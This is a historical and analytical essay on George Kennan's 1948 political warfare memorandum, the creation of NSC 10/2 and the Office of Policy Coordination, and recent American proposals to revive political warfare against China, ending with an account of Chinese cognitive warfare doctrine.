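# George Kennan's Political Warfare and AI-Era Influence Competition

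## What did Kennan's 1948 memorandum propose?

The term political warfare is used for what governments do to get their way abroad without fighting, such as forming alliances, giving economic aid, broadcasting, secretly funding foreign parties and helping resistance movements. Writers disagree about how many of these activities it should cover. The best-known definition comes from a top secret memorandum of 4 May 1948 by the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which the diplomat George Kennan headed. Within weeks the Truman administration had turned a modified version of the memorandum's proposal into a directive, NSC 10/2, and a covert action office, the Office of Policy Coordination (OPC). Kennan came to regret his part in it. American writers on rivalry with China now quote the memorandum again, at a time when governments have begun to use AI in their propaganda.

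In his *Telegraphic Message from Moscow of February 22, 1946*, now called the Long Telegram, Kennan, a Russia specialist, traced the Kremlin's outlook to the insecurity of rulers who knew that their system compared badly with Western ones and so feared contact with the West. He thought the United States should meet Soviet pressure with the "adroit and vigilant application of counterforce" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *George Kennan*), short of military action. This approach became known as containment. In April 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall told him to set up a planning unit and to recommend within two weeks what to do about Europe's economic distress. When Kennan asked for more guidance, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), Marshall replied, "Avoid trivia." The Marshall Plan, officially the European Recovery Program (ERP), was the political and economic kind of containment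 that Kennan preferred. The military kind worried him because he thought it would get in the way of recovery.

Kennan's memorandum was a staff paper, and he may not have drafted it himself. The official text, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1945-1950, Emergence of the Intelligence Establishment*, has no drafting information. In *George Kennan and the Inauguration of Political Warfare*, the historian Sarah-Jane Corke concludes that John Paton Davies, one of Kennan's subordinates, probably wrote the first draft. She bases this on a 1952 letter in which Davies reminded Kennan that he, Davies, had at least helped draft the original papers. Kennan spent part of the spring of 1948 in hospital and recovering, but he returned to the office on 19 April, eleven days before the date on the surviving draft. He rarely let a staff paper out without his approval, and he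 presented this one himself.

### The definition

The staff began by calling political warfare "the logical application of Clausewitz's doctrine in time of peace." Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*, had held that war is a continuation of politics by other means. The staff applied this idea to peacetime. If a state at war is still pursuing its politics, a state at peace can pursue the same ends by every means except fighting. In the "broadest definition", political warfare is a state's use of "all the means at a nation's command, short of war," to pursue its national objectives.

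The staff divided the means of political warfare into overt and covert operations. Its examples of overt operations, which the government conducts openly, were political alliances, economic measures such as the ERP, and "white" propaganda (which names its true source). In covert operations, the government hides its role so that it can plausibly deny responsibility. The staff's examples were secret support for "friendly" foreign elements, "black" psychological warfare (which conceals its source or attributes the message to someone else), and even encouragement of underground resistance in hostile states.

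The staff's definition of political warfare covered much more than the secret work the government had already authorized. Five weeks earlier, a CIA directive had limited "covert psychological operations" to information and persuasion, "short of physical", with the American role always concealed. The staff's definition added money, resistance movements and all open diplomacy.

The memorandum took the British Empire and the Kremlin as its models. It attributed the empire's success partly to political warfare, and argued that Lenin had combined Marx with Clausewitz so well that the Kremlin now practised it better than anyone in history. According to the memorandum, Americans were handicapped, chiefly by "a popular attachment to the concept of a basic difference between peace and ...". They also saw war as a kind of sporting contest with no politics in it, looked for political cure-alls, and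 would not face "the perpetual rhythm of struggle, in and out of war". Kennan had made a similar complaint about sport in July 1946, in a paper excerpted as *George Kennan’s Draft on Information Policy on Relations with Russia*, where he wrote that the press covered diplomacy "like a ball game".

The staff believed the government was already waging political warfare, "in part consciously and in part unconsciously", first through the Truman Doctrine of aid to countries under Communist pressure, then through the ERP, and then by sponsoring Western Union, the new West European defence pact. The official editors withheld the next line and a half. Kennan's *The Inauguration of Organized Political Warfare* (1948), the draft of 30 April, probably shows what they removed, a reference to covert American activities in the Italian election, which the Christian Democrats had won that month. The new element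 in the staff's proposal was organisation, because they feared having to "scramble into impromptu covert operations" like those again.

In *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test*, Matt Armstrong (2025), a former member of the board that oversaw US international broadcasting, thinks Kennan's debt to Clausewitz is real and that a translation explains it. He suggests that Kennan used the 1943 English version by O. J. Matthijs Jolles, in which war continues political intercourse "with an admixture of other means". The later and now standard version by Michael Howard and Peter Paret has "addition". Armstrong considers the difference profound, because an addition sits on top of politics, whereas an admixture blends into it, so that bargaining, persuasion and pressure continue during the war and after it. In this reading, political warfare is the same intercourse with a different mix of means,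 none of them military.

That is a fair reading of the passage, though Armstrong says only that Kennan "likely" relied on Jolles, and the memorandum quotes no translation. With either word, the staff's argument has a logical gap. The staff needed to show that peacetime politics is a kind of war, but cited Clausewitz, who argued that war is a kind of politics. His claim does not imply theirs, just as the fact that all surgery is medicine does not make all medicine surgery.

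### The four projects

Paragraph 7 turned the concept into a list of work.

Project a proposed "Liberation Committees". Trusted private citizens would form a public American committee to sponsor prominent refugees from the Soviet bloc, such as Stanisław Mikołajczyk of Poland and Ferenc Nagy of Hungary. The refugees would remain public figures, with "access to printing presses and microphones", give people in their home countries a reason to keep resisting, and be ready to form the core of liberation movements if war came. The staff called this primarily an overt operation and presented it as a revival of an American tradition of private citizens banding together for the freedom of foreigners. But the government would guide the committee covertly and possibly give it covert help, so even the most open of the four projects combined the overt and covert methods in the memorandum's definition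 of political warfare.

Project b is missing from the official text, where a bracket marks one heading and two paragraphs as still secret. In the 30 April draft the heading is "Underground Activities behind the Iron Curtain", and the aim is to keep in touch with, sustain and influence movements resisting Kremlin rule. Most of the draft's description of the project concerns concealment. Unlike CIA operations, which involved the government directly, the project would follow what the staff took to be the British and Soviet practice of "remote and deeply concealed official control of clandestine operations". The government would give money and general direction to one or more private American organisations, perhaps posing as businesses, run by citizens of about the calibre of Allen Dulles, a wartime intelligence officer and future CIA director. Their field offices in Europe and Asia would find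 representatives of the underground movements living in free countries, who would pass the help across the border, with each step making it harder to show that Washington was responsible.

Historians have described this project in stronger terms. Corke, following an earlier book by Peter Grose, lists guerrilla units, sabotage forces and rebellions among its methods. None of those words is in the draft of 30 April. They may reflect changes made in the four days before the final version, or what the OPC's charter later allowed. The draft is the safer guide to what Kennan's staff had in mind at the end of April. Sustaining an armed underground would have been a serious step even as the draft describes it.

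Under project c, the government would support local anti-Communists in free countries under threat, again through private intermediaries. These intermediaries had to be separate from the organisations in the other projects, so that if one was exposed the rest would not be. The draft names the Italian election as the model and France as the first place to apply it. The staff had reports that Communists planned to disrupt the ERP in France through strikes, and they warned that the whole programme would be in jeopardy without immediate help for anti-Communist labour groups there.

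Project d, "Preventive Direct Action in Free Countries", is absent from the 30 April draft. It was for cases of "critical necessity" and covered guarding Venezuelan oil fields against sabotage, blowing up or disabling Near Eastern oil installations that Soviet forces were about to capture, and protecting or moving individuals whom the Kremlin threatened. Destroying oil installations ahead of an advancing army does not fit easily with the phrase "short of war".

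### The directorate

The staff proposed a directorate with complete authority over covert political warfare. "One man must be boss," they wrote. The directorate would be able to start operations and to take over or abolish those that the CIA and military commanders abroad were already running. The Secretary of State would choose the director, who would answer to him and begin with eight officers, four from State and four from the defence side. The draft called the body the Directorate of Political Warfare Operations, but the final recommendation gave it a blander name, the "Consultative (or Evaluation) Board of the National Security Council".

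The dull name was part of the cover. The directorate was to sit inside the secretariat of the National Security Council, the committee that advises the president on foreign and military policy. The draft includes an explanation that the official text mostly omits. Covert work should not be physically in the State Department, especially because the department could not hide such large sums in its budget. Placing the directorate in the council's secretariat would conceal it, keep it under the Secretary of State's direct command, and make it easy to meet with the military.

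The memorandum argues that the Secretary of State should direct both open diplomacy and secret operations because they serve the same policy, and one would undercut the other if they were directed separately. But the State Department was also defending its territory. In March and April 1948 the armed services were pressing for their own psychological warfare agency, and Assistant Secretary George Allen had urged his superiors to reply that such warfare was "in its essence a political activity" and therefore State's business. The CIA had held the covert psychological mission since December. Around 1 May the head of its propaganda group proposed to take policy direction from State but tell it nothing about methods, so that diplomats could truthfully deny knowing. Kennan's staff gave up that protection, because under their plan the Secretary would know about the operations and deniability would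 depend on the cover holding.

Corke thinks the rivalry explains more than the Soviet threat does. That spring Kennan had ordered a halt to two CIA schemes, a propaganda transmitter in Germany and leaflets carried by balloon, and the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had told his men to ignore Kennan. The memorandum appeared less than a month later. Its vocabulary also fits her account. Officials had until then spoken of "psychological" warfare, and a CIA historian whom Corke quotes considered the two terms interchangeable, but "political" suited Kennan better because political matters traditionally belong to the State Department. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is "Political Warfare"?* (2023) credits Kennan with coining the term, but American officers in the Second World War already knew it and had dismissed it as "too British". The timing and wording strongly support Corke's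 case, but it is weaker as a full explanation because Italy and the French unions gave the staff real operations to organise, whoever ran the CIA.

### How much does the definition cover?

In 1956 William H. Jackson, who had chaired President Eisenhower's committee on international information, objected that the term "political warfare" was too broad. He wanted a name for a fourth kind of effort, separate from diplomacy, economics and military force. In a passage that Armstrong reprints in the essay *Political warfare*, Jackson wrote that the term covered "practically everything, except the use of force," that a government does to gain its ends against a potential enemy.

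Jackson was, if anything, generous, because he supplied an enemy that the definition of 4 May does not mention. The draft followed "national objectives" with "to further its influence and authority and to weaken those of its adversaries". Somebody apparently struck those words out by hand, and they are not in the final text, though it is not clear why. Their removal changed the definition from one about gaining on a rival to one about achieving a nation's own objectives.

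Frank Hoffman (2014), in *On Not-So-New Warfare*, objected to the word "warfare" because it means fighting, which measures short of war do not involve. His stronger objection was that propaganda, sanctions and subversion continue after a war starts, so it makes little sense to confine them to peacetime. One answer is that "short of war" limits the means used rather than when they are used, as Armstrong's "admixture" also implies, but the staff's opening sentence says "in time of peace". Hoffman also found no violence in the activities Kennan listed, which is roughly true of the overt examples in the definition but plainly untrue of project d.

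James Burnham, a former Marxist who had worked for the OPC, offered a narrower account in 1961. He wrote that true political warfare is a form of war, "not mere rivalry or competition". Its general aim is to impose one's will on an opponent, and each campaign seeks to increase one's own power or reduce the opponent's. The prize might be a nation or a single trade union. Armstrong builds on Burnham and treats hostility as the defining feature, describing political warfare as the use of power "with hostile intent", by open or hidden means short of combat, for political objectives. Paul A. Smith, in *On Political War* (1989), likewise required an opponent whom one side means to compel. He warned against defining political warfare by secrecy, which he considered one way of conducting it.

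Three cases show what is at stake in the choice.

Kennan's definition of political warfare is broad enough to include an ordinary trade agreement. When two friendly governments cut tariffs on each other's timber and machinery because both expect to be richer, each is using a means at its command, short of war, to pursue a national objective. Burnham and Armstrong would exclude the agreement because it has no opponent. If it counts, the term no longer distinguishes political warfare from ordinary foreign policy.

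The Marshall Plan, which Kennan's staff included by name, is harder to classify. Under Burnham's test, it counts as political warfare if its purpose was to keep Western Europe out of Soviet hands, but not if it was to rebuild factories and revive trade. The Foreign Service Journal describes Kennan as seeing it in the first way, as the initial step towards a political balance of power there. Armstrong's test is even harder to apply, because the recipients were willing and any hostility was towards a third party. A narrow definition therefore either splits the programme in two or excludes the instrument Kennan valued most. This case is the best argument for his broad definition, because a government that treats aid as economics and propaganda as war may never ask whether they serve the same goal.

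Secretly funding a foreign party to keep a rival's allies out of office counts as political warfare under almost any definition. Kennan's definition also includes the Marshall Plan and distinguishes the two only by the word "covert," which obscures the difference a voter would mind most. The narrower definitions focus on the struggle against an opponent but overlook the people from whom the funding is hidden. In Italy, the opponent was the Soviet Union and its local allies, but Washington hid its role from the citizens of a friendly country who were choosing their own government.

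## What happened when the United States tried it?

The United States was already running covert propaganda when Kennan's staff wrote their memorandum. On 17 December 1947 the National Security Council had approved a secret directive, NSC 4-A, ordering the CIA to conduct "covert psychological operations" against Soviet and Soviet-inspired activities. The CIA got the work largely because no other agency would take it. In November, on the advice of Secretary of Defense James Forrestal and the service secretaries, Truman had assigned it to the State Department, but Secretary of State George Marshall objected. According to the State Department's historians, he disliked the word "warfare" and asked whether the programme would conflict with his policy of telling only the truth on the Voice of America, the government's radio station. He also feared that exposure would damage the credibility of the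 Marshall Plan.

The CIA had practical advantages. The Church Committee, the Senate body that investigated American intelligence in 1975 and 1976, pointed out that a third of the agency's staff had served in the wartime Office of Strategic Services. The CIA also had money it could spend without vouchers, so nobody had to ask Congress for more. The agency's lawyer, Lawrence Houston, had advised in September that Congress would have to authorise such work first, but the council relied instead on a loosely worded clause in the law that had created the CIA.

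### The Italian election

The first large test was Italy, where the Communists and their Socialist allies had a chance of winning the April 1948 election. Corke describes a CIA group under James Angleton, another veteran of the wartime service, passing dollars to front organisations. American officials also bribed public officials and gave money to political parties.

Much of the campaign was open. Frank Sinatra, Eleanor Roosevelt and the boxer Rocky Graziano spoke to Italians on the Voice of America, which warned that a Communist victory could end Marshall Plan aid. Priests in the United States urged parishioners to write to their relatives in Italy. Pope Pius XII, at first ambivalent, threatened to refuse absolution to anyone who planned to vote Communist. Italians could again see *Ninotchka*, a Hollywood satire of Soviet life starring Greta Garbo. Corke puts the cost of the propaganda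 and other political operations at $10 million to $20 million.

The Christian Democrats won 48.5 percent of the vote. Corke calls the tactics successful, but we can't tell from the result alone which ones mattered, or whether the secret ones mattered at all. Italian voters had also seen Communists seize power in Czechoslovakia two months earlier, and the threats to withhold aid and absolution from them were public. Still, the victory left officials in Washington with what one account quoted by Corke calls a "sense of omnipotence" and a belief that political warfare worked.

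### Kennan and Hillenkoetter

The dispute over control began before the Italian result. Two weeks before the council approved NSC 4-A, the CIA's deputy director, Edwin Wright, wrote that his agency's foreign operations would "not permit supervision of these activities by other agencies". On the day of the vote, Kennan advised his superiors that the State Department should judge every proposed operation on its merits. NSC 4-A did not settle the dispute. It made the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, responsible for keeping operations consistent with foreign policy, which he took to mean that he had to consult State but did not have to defer to it.

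In his memorandum of May 1948, Kennan tried to settle the question in State's favour. Arthur Darling claims in *The Central Intelligence Agency* (1953) that Kennan chose the word "political" for this purpose. Darling, the CIA's first in-house historian, was partisan. The agency put a note at the front of his history warning that it had a "definite and sometimes controversial" point of view and that Darling tended to blame State, the FBI and the military for the CIA's early troubles. But Hillenkoetter's replies to Kennan's plan support Darling's claim, because he consistently wrote "psychological" where Kennan had written "political".

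The Church Committee's staff thought the change of term was substantive, because political action meant intervening directly in foreign elections, while psychological operations worked through the media. Corke answers that the CIA had already intervened directly in Italy. It had, but its directive of March 1948 covered only "information and persuasion", which does not readily describe paying a political party. The broader term may have helped Kennan claim bureaucratic territory, and it also gave officers written authority for what they were already doing.

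Hillenkoetter had never much wanted covert operations. In October 1947 he had thought they were a job for the military. Now he argued that a second organisation would duplicate his own. He also objected that Kennan's plan would create "AUTHORITY in a delicate field of operations — without the RESPONSIBILITY", because the State Department would choose the operations and someone else would be responsible for them.

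In a memorandum of 19 May, Kennan admitted that the ideal place for the new director was inside the CIA, but he objected to the agency's "personalities and organization" and preferred to "let the CIA sleeping dog lie". He also suggested inviting his friend Allen Dulles, who was then leading a review of the CIA, either to replace Hillenkoetter or to run covert operations. Dulles's group had just sent the council a report that was also sceptical of the status quo.

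The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* (1948) records a compromise that Forrestal and Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, reached on 28 May. Covert operations would stay in the CIA, in an office with "considerable autonomy", whose head could appeal over the director to the council. They offered Dulles the post, but he declined. The bargaining continued, and on 8 June Kennan wrote that State must have "intimate direction and control" or the government should drop political warfare for the time being. The next day Hillenkoetter proposed to "let State run it" and leave the CIA out. The administration needed secret funds before Congress adjourned, which helped to end the argument. On 16 June Kennan recommended the latest draft as "probably the best arrangement we can get at this time."

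### NSC 10/2

The council approved the directive, NSC 10/2, on 17 June 1948. It defined covert operations as anything the government did or sponsored against hostile foreign states and groups, or to help friendly ones, as long as American responsibility was not evident to unauthorised people. If they uncovered the operation anyway, Washington had to be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for it. The State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* reprints the definition.

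The list of permitted activities was long:

- propaganda and economic warfare
- "preventive direct action", which included sabotage, demolition and evacuation
- subversion of hostile states, including help for guerrillas, underground resistance and refugee liberation groups
- support for local anti-Communists in threatened free countries

The council excluded open combat by regular forces, espionage, counter-espionage and military deception.

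The deniability clause protected the government from foreign accusations, but it also gave officials a reason to write little down. The State Department's historians think officials may have deliberately kept few records of this period. That still makes it hard to establish who approved what.

### The Soviet threat or Kennan's ambition?

In the usual account, Soviet actions drove the move from NSC 4-A to NSC 10/2. The Church Committee's staff history cites the Communist coup in Prague, the strikes in France and Italy, and a March cable from General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Europe, who felt that war might come "with dramatic suddenness". Intelligence analysts found no evidence that Moscow intended to start a war, but the alarm was real. Corke disagrees with this account, writing that the change "owes more to the personality, perception, and ego of George Kennan" than to anything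 else.

Part of her case is chronological. The Berlin blockade, which some accounts list among the causes, began about a week after the council approved NSC 10/2. Moreover, Kennan did not expect the Soviet Union to go to war.

Her best evidence is that Kennan changed his position that spring. In March the council's staff produced NSC 7, a paper that called for a worldwide "counter-offensive" against communism and support for underground resistance, even inside the Soviet Union. Kennan complained that this broke with existing policy and set the paper aside for a time. He also stopped the CIA's planned leaflets and broadcasts as too "aggressive". But by early May his own staff were proposing underground activities behind the Iron Curtain. His view of the risks may have changed in those weeks, but the clearest difference between the schemes he blocked and the one he proposed is that he would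 control his own.

NSC 7 also shows the limit of Corke's argument. Kennan did not write it, and by her own account the departments that criticised it found it too vague to use but did not object to a counter-offensive. In April the council's advisers were already pressing the CIA to move faster. The United States would probably have expanded covert operations in 1948 without Kennan. His personality better explains the form the expansion took, a semi-independent office inside an agency whose director he did not trust.

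### How control failed

In *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Kennan)*, dated 30 June 1948, Kennan listed six candidates to head the new office, with Frank Wisner first. Others had recommended Wisner, a State Department official with a background in secret intelligence, but Kennan wrote, "I personally have no knowledge of his ability."

On 6 August Kennan, Hillenkoetter, Wisner and three other officials met to decide how NSC 10/2 would work. Kennan demanded to know the specific objectives of every operation, and the methods whenever they involved political decisions. He would decide whether each project was politically desirable, and he accepted accountability for those decisions. Hillenkoetter agreed, on condition that the State Department take political responsibility for what followed.

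Other parts of the understanding undid its promise of close supervision. Wisner obtained direct access to State and Defense without going through the CIA hierarchy. He had to tell Hillenkoetter only about "important" projects and decisions, and because nobody defined the term, Wisner in practice decided what to report. Those present also agreed that the work required the "greatest flexibility and freedom" from ordinary regulations, which exempted the office from most of the rules that make supervision possible.

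OPC opened on 1 September 1948. Its bland name was part of the cover story that it only coordinated CIA activities with national policy. According to Edward Lilly, an observer quoted in the CIA's internal history, *Office of Policy Coordination 1948-1952, Volume I* (1973), OPC was reluctant to tell the CIA's intelligence side about its operations, and the CIA handled OPC's requests for intelligence as if they came from another agency. This separation gave OPC more freedom but "removed the single responsible authority" who could decide whether an operation fitted American policy.

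The 10/2 Panel, made up of Kennan for State and General Joseph McNarney for the military, was supposed to fill the gap. According to Corke, it had no formal procedure for discussing or approving individual projects. Kennan met Wisner every week, but they spoke in very general terms, and one observer remembered the panel's meetings as a "stereotyped chore". Yet the Foreign Service Journal reports that Kennan and his aide Robert Joyce helped to plan some of OPC's operations behind the Iron Curtain, which made Kennan a participant in work he was meant to judge. Later supervisors also took part in work they were meant to judge. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Director for Policy Coordination, Central Intelligence Agency (Wisner)*, Wisner reported with approval that James Webb, Lovett's successor, "began to spark off a number of ideas" at one of their weekly meetings.

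Hillenkoetter's warning about authority without responsibility came true, though not exactly as he had foreseen. Kennan had accepted responsibility for the operations but reviewed few of them closely. Houston told Hillenkoetter in a memorandum that October that he was legally answerable for the secret money but could not direct its use. Houston wanted the council either to give the director full control of OPC's staff, funds and projects, or to state that he provided only administrative support. The council did neither. Day-to-day authority passed to Wisner, who soon developed his own loyalty to OPC and its mission.

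The Church Committee found that between 1949 and 1952 OPC's staff rose from 302 to 2,812, with another 3,142 people on contract overseas, and its foreign stations rose from 7 to 47. Kennan was not solely to blame for this growth. In April 1950 the council adopted NSC 68, which called for covert operations to stir up unrest in the Soviet satellites, and in June the Korean War created a demand for paramilitary work. By then he no longer directed the Policy Planning Staff. Bureaucratic habit also contributed, because a permanent office needed a regular budget and had to run projects each year to justify the next year's funding.

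General Walter Bedell Smith, who replaced Hillenkoetter in October 1950, ended the arrangement within a few days. He had Wisner tell the departments that the understanding of 6 August no longer applied and that their guidance would come to the CIA as a whole. He did this without changing NSC 10/2, which suggests that a more forceful director could have claimed the same authority in 1948. An amendment he obtained in April 1951 dealt with a separate dispute, over covert operations in wartime. Smith found it harder to control the scale of the work. In 1951 he asked the council to review it and got a new coordinating board, which the CIA's historian describes as a "frail reed". The following year he appointed a group of senior officers, soon nicknamed "the murder board", to cut OPC's commitments by up to a third. The group marked many projects for closure but found closing them complicated. In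 August 1952 Smith merged OPC with the CIA's espionage branch.

The same history gives OPC a mixed record. It credits American-backed unions in France with defeating the port strikes that Communists had called to stop the first American aid shipments. It also describes failures, including some "ill-starred" ventures into film-making. In North Korea, OPC's officers found too little civilian resistance to build networks on. The historian would not claim victory over the Soviet Union and called the contest a "see-saw" affair. That verdict is probably generous, since the history is the agency's own.

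### The Free Europe Committee

Kennan's staff had proposed a public American committee to sponsor refugees from the Soviet bloc, and OPC set one up. By August 1948 officials were discussing a "philanthropic organization" for the purpose, according to the summary of the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1948). In February 1949 Kennan and Wisner recommended the plan to the new secretary of state, Dean Acheson. OPC rented offices in New York and arranged the secret funding, while Kennan helped recruit respectable public figures. Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war, turned him down, but Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, agreed to be chairman. Dwight Eisenhower joined as a member.

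The Free Europe Committee announced its formation on 1 June 1949. It said it would find suitable work for democratic exiles, show them American democracy and broadcast their voices to their own peoples. Three weeks later Acheson told reporters that the State Department was "very happy to see the formation of this group", as though it were a private initiative.

The committee's main activity was Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to the Soviet satellites from Munich and other sites. A sister committee later founded Radio Liberty for the Soviet Union itself. These stations were neither clearly white nor clearly black propaganda, because listeners heard real exiles on a station that gave its real name but did not know that the American government was paying for it.

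Kennan had a diplomatic reason for keeping the exiles at a distance. In a 1954 letter quoted by the Wilson Center, he explained that desk officers who dealt with the East European governments should not also be entertaining people "interested only in the overthrow of the regime in question". That reason justifies a separate organisation but does not by itself justify hiding the money, which also kept the committee's true sponsor from the American public. Even so, the project was among OPC's most durable, and both radio stations were still broadcasting in 1971, long after OPC had disappeared.

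### Kennan's second thoughts

In 1950, as he prepared to leave the State Department, Kennan asked to be relieved of his responsibility for covert operations. His request to Webb, *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Kennan)*, shows very little of his later regret. He wrote that the idea for the organisation had been "largely my own" and that he still considered covert political warfare "indispensable" to a successful policy towards the Soviet Union. He praised Wisner for working "loyally and valiantly" in discouraging conditions.

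Kennan complained that the government had given the operations too little freedom, and he did not suggest that OPC had escaped his control. Security officials obstructed the travel of former Communists, whom he considered central to any ideological resistance, and hiring rules kept out useful people. He was also angry that the CIA had reported a State Department official to the FBI as possibly disloyal after the official had given political guidance in good faith. Kennan did not name the man, but the CIA's history describes a 1949 loyalty investigation of John Paton Davies that the agency had "inadvertently" set off. Kennan wanted no successor appointed until Washington fixed these problems.

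Kennan is supposed to have told the Church Committee in 1975 that "the political warfare initiative was the greatest mistake I ever made". This report takes the quotation from later books by Peter Grose and Stephen Ambrose, as cited by the Wilson Center. The committee's staff history prints a related passage from his testimony of 28 October, in which he said that the office "did not work out at all the way I had conceived it". He explained that he and his colleagues had wanted a facility for occasional use, and that "there might be years" when they would not need it.

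The committee's staff accepted this, and Kennan's directorate was to begin with only eight officers, which does suggest something small. But his recollection was more flattering than the documents support. In 1948 his staff had written of a "perpetual rhythm of struggle" and wanted a permanent organisation so that the government would not have to improvise. They had several projects ready for it, including liberation committees and underground networks, which a government cannot use once and then set aside.

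Kennan had complained that others spoiled his design. In a 1985 *Foreign Affairs* article he went further and regretted the original decision to set up facilities for secret operations. He wrote that such work was "not in character for this country" because it conflicted with American standards and compromised diplomacy in other areas. Marshall had raised a similar objection in 1947.

Kennan made exceptions, at least in private. In the late 1960s, after the press revealed that the CIA had funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an international organisation of anti-Communist intellectuals, he wrote to one of its leaders that he had "never felt the slightest pangs of conscience about it". He argued that the United States had no ministry of culture and that the CIA deserved praise for filling the gap. He wrote that letter before he publicly expressed regret, but he defended the Free Europe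 Committee afterwards, in a 1989 letter to one of its former officials. Without the committee, he argued, the refugees would have felt abandoned by American society, and Stalinists would have exploited their bitterness. He defended the committee for what it had done for the exiles and did not address its secret funding in his argument.

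## Why has the idea been revived for rivalry with China?

In April 2026 David Maxwell, a retired US Army Special Forces colonel, proposed political warfare as America's grand strategy in an essay for the news agency UPI. Small Wars Journal's *The Missing Framework* (2026) quotes much of the essay. Maxwell starts from Kennan's 1948 definition, gives the Marshall Plan and Voice of America as examples, and writes that the United States "once practiced this with discipline." The history of OPC does not support this claim, but he argues mainly from what China and its partners are doing now.

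In *The Missing War* (2025), also in Small Wars Journal, Maxwell argued that American military deterrence prevents open war between major powers and therefore pushes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea towards propaganda, cyber operations, proxy forces and economic pressure. Strategists use the term "grey zone" for hostile activity like this that stays below the level of open fighting. Armstrong makes the same point by comparing American deterrence to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. In *Political warfare* he writes that China and Russia "would be dumb" not to go around American defences.

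The South China Sea is the best example. In *Political Warfare against Intervention Forces*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, Kerry Gershaneck and Eric Chan describe how China claimed vast areas of it, built artificial islands and turned them into fortified military bases without provoking much of a response. In 2012 a Chinese militia of fishing boats blocked the Philippine navy at Scarborough Reef while the coast guard waited nearby. Two years later militia boats rammed Vietnamese ships that tried to reach a Chinese oil rig in disputed waters. None of these steps seemed worth a war to the other side.

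The example shows that deterrence leaves gaps, but it is weaker evidence that political warfare would fill them. China strengthened its position in the South China Sea mainly with ships, dredgers and concrete, and it isn't obvious that better American broadcasting or a new office in Washington would have stopped it.

### The proposals

Maxwell complains that departments in Washington work separately and respond to each crisis as it comes. He sorts the work into four domains: narrative, which he defines as the alignment of values, interests and actions; influence; economic statecraft; and security assistance, including an American presence abroad. He wants a "conversion mechanism" to join them up, a body with authority to set priorities across departments and tie strategy to budgets. If Washington wanted to help a Pacific island state resist Chinese pressure, for example, this body could make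 the aid, naval visits and broadcasts follow one plan. He insists that it not be another committee. He also wants a campaign plan for each region and more staff who know the languages and cultures.

His model is NSDD 32, an eight-page directive that Ronald Reagan signed in 1982, which set out a strategy against the Soviet Union. In his December 2025 essay he also called for a "Political Warfare Service", a successor to the wartime Office of Strategic Services, and cited the DISRUPT Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, as a sign that legislators saw the need. National Security Journal's *Congress's DISRUPT Act* gives the same interpretation of the bill. But by that article's own description, the bill would require an interagency plan to disrupt cooperation among the four countries, which is much less than the service he proposed.

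The advocates agree that someone should be in charge but disagree about who. Kennan wanted the State Department. The Special Operations Association of America's *America Must Rediscover Political Warfare* gives the lead to the National Security Council. John Lee of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes in *How to Engage and Prevail in Political Warfare against China* that political leaders set the strategy and the defence establishment lead the work abroad. His memo is the last of four, written after the Chinese Communist Party's congress of October 2022.

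Lee concentrates on information and influence. He thinks Beijing's main weapon is a set of "grand narratives": Chinese dominance is normal and inevitable, the party's aims will never change, nobody can deter it, and the United States is a weakening and unreliable ally. An official who believes all this will conclude, even before China makes a specific threat or offer, that resistance is pointless. Lee wants the United States and Australia to spread their own narratives, such as that China is "a lonely great power", and to tie them to events. They would present trouble in the Chinese property market, for instance, as evidence of how badly the party runs the economy. Dedicated teams would have to get their version out first and keep repeating it.

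Lee argues that China's narratives have helped make most Southeast Asian governments reluctant to defend their own interests and have drawn the Solomon Islands towards Beijing. He writes that material factors alone cannot explain these trends. But Southeast Asian countries are close to China and trade heavily with it, which gives their governments good reasons for caution regardless of China's narratives. Lee needs a case in which Chinese persuasion moved a government against its material interests, and the region's reluctance is not clearly one.

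### What Chinese doctrine contains

The oldest part of Chinese practice is united front work, the party's effort to win over or neutralise people outside it. Gershaneck and Chan trace it to the Chinese Civil War, when the party's United Front Work Department courted warlords, intellectuals, ethnic minorities and rival political groups with appeals to nationalism and offers of temporary cooperation. The aim was to "defeat enemies one by one". Under Xi Jinping, the party has given the department a larger foreign mission and expects every party member to contribute. Targets abroad include business and political elites and people of Chinese descent.

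Because of that last target, a government might treat its citizens of Chinese descent as suspects. It would be suspecting the wrong people, and Beijing could use the discrimination in its propaganda. Gershaneck and Chan cite a count of 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, about 90 percent of which involved Chinese citizens. Americans of Chinese descent were very unlikely to be recruited.

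China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are responsible for the "three warfares". Public opinion warfare seeks support at home and abroad. Psychological warfare tries to demoralise enemy soldiers and civilians, and legal warfare uses domestic and international law to justify China's actions and restrict what its opponent can do. Gershaneck and Chan expect all three in a conflict over Taiwan. China might send its coast guard and fishing militia ahead of the navy and call a blockade a law-enforcement "quarantine", so that Taiwan or the United States would have to fire first on apparent civilians. Meanwhile, families on American bases might receive false orders and warnings about their relatives' safety. These are forecasts, but Gershaneck and Chan base many of them on what the party did in the civil war and in Hong Kong in 2019.

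Gershaneck and Chan also say the Chinese civil war shows that Kennan's definition was incomplete. In 1948, while his staff were writing about means "short of war", Chinese Communists were combining political warfare with battlefield victories. They treated many prisoners leniently and absorbed hundreds of thousands of them into their own army. So although Gershaneck and Chan quote Kennan's definition, they use the term more broadly, to include political warfare that continues once fighting has begun.

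Cognitive domain operations are the newest addition. In *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025), Hoffman quotes several Chinese military authors on the subject. Major General He Fuchu predicted in 2017 that "the human brain will become a new combat space." Three other authors describe using fear, anxiety and suspicion to create mistrust inside an enemy's ranks and make its leaders doubt their decisions. Another wants to combine such "soft killing" with physical attacks on command centres and early-warning systems. Researchers from a Chinese psychological warfare unit have called for faster work on real-time social media propaganda, synthetic voices and the automated analysis of public mood online.

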